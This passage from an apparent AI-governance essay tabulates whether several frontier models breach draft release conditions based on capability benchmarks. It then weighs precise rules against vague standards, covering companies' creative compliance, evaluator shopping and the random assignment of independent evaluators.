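| ECI lead at the model's own cost | Breach | Undetermined | Breach | Undetermined | ECI score for Mythos Preview; costs per task for Opus 5.5 and Astra |
| Faster progress by rivals | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined | When rivals would have advanced without the launch |
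| Fixed limit at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking | No breach | Undetermined | Breach | Undetermined | Ratings of the two newer Claude models on OpenAI's scale |
| Draft condition | Undetermined | Undetermined | Breach | Undetermined | Comparable hacking scores for the Claude models; ECI score for Mythos Preview |

The category rule is the only one that all four models break, and most strong models would break it too. Mythos Preview breaks it because of its time horizon, and Opus 5.5 because of its narrow lead on Terminal-Bench.

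Nobody named tests in advance for these models, so the last row assumes that an evaluator would have chosen the ECI and, for the three recent models, ExploitGym. Astra's lead on ExploitGym was well above the draft's five-point margin. Astra would probably exceed the twelve-month limit too. By 23 April 2026, OpenAI's releases that year had added nearly six points to the ECI record in one edition and 6.6 in another, and Astra then set a new record.

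Whether Opus 5.5 passes depends on which test is used. It passes the draft's index limit because Astra was probably the better model. On ExploitBench it would automatically pass the hacking limit, because Astra scored 100 per cent and no model can score five points higher. On ExploitGym it would breach the limit with a score above 47.4 per cent, but its result is missing.

Of the 36 verdicts, 19 are undetermined, but missing test scores are much easier to obtain than facts about rivals' plans or private models. The draft requires only the company's own scores and those of models on general sale, so an evaluator with access could fill the gaps by running the tests. If the draft also presumed a breach whenever a score was missing, its three undetermined verdicts would become provisional breaches. This would be unfair to Anthropic in the case of Claude 3 Opus, because it had no way to know which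 test it would need, but not to a company that had agreed to the tests beforehand.

### Precise rules and vague standards

Legal scholars have long compared precise rules with vaguer standards. In the distinction Louis Kaplow draws in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or agency decides what a standard requires afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. The sample condition is therefore a rule, while the promise Moskovitz remembered, not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier, is a standard.

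Kaplow argues that a rule costs more to write than a standard but less to apply, so it suits conduct that happens often. Suppose a rule costs $5 million to write and $100,000 to apply to each model, while a standard costs $500,000 to write and $1 million to apply. The two cost the same in total at five models. New models took the ECI lead about seven times a year between early 2024 and June 2026, and for seven models the rule costs $5.7 million and the standard $7.5 million. But saturated benchmarks might force somebody to rewrite the rule every year, and the standard would then be cheaper in a year when only four models took the lead.

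Companies also have to work out what the law requires. A company benefits from knowing the margin before it decides whether to spend a billion dollars on a training run. Under a standard, it may spend the money and then learn that it can't use the model, or it may hold back more than anyone wanted.

Kaplow argues that rules can be as complex as standards. Critics often complain that rules forbid harmless conduct and permit harmful conduct, but they are usually comparing a simple rule with a complex standard. Adding the hacking test to the index, for instance, makes the draft better at catching specialists without leaving a judge to decide later what it means.

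Precise wording lets a company comply with a condition while defeating its purpose. Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan's *The Elusive Spirit of the Law* (1991) calls this creative compliance and describes how companies used it to keep debts off their balance sheets. Under the draft, a company could release a model that leads by 2.9 points on the index and 4.9 on the hacking test. The model could lead by any amount in biology, because the draft names no biology test. The company could also sell two specialised models that each stay within the margins but are much more powerful when a customer uses them together.

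A standard would let the decision-maker treat any of these as a breach, so the outcome depends heavily on who decides. A company that interprets "meaningfully" for itself will probably find that very few of its releases qualify. If an independent panel interprets it, creative compliance becomes riskier because the company can't tell exactly how far it may go. The panel's decisions would gradually make the word's meaning clearer, but the first companies to release models would have little guidance.

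A condition can combine an exact threshold with judgement. The European procedure pairs a compute threshold with an open-ended power to designate equivalent models, and the draft could likewise let the evaluator find a breach when other conduct has an equivalent effect. One option in Anthropic's framework limits this kind of discretion by letting a government agency act only on listed violations. One of these would be a finding, in the company's risk assessment or the independent evaluation, that its models pose a significant risk of catastrophe despite their safeguards. The agency would follow a rule, but the evaluator would make much of the judgement about what counts as significant.

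Companies would then have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator. To prevent this, Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, at least when the stakes are high. The draft condition needs a similar provision, because it calls the evaluator independent without specifying who appoints or pays it.
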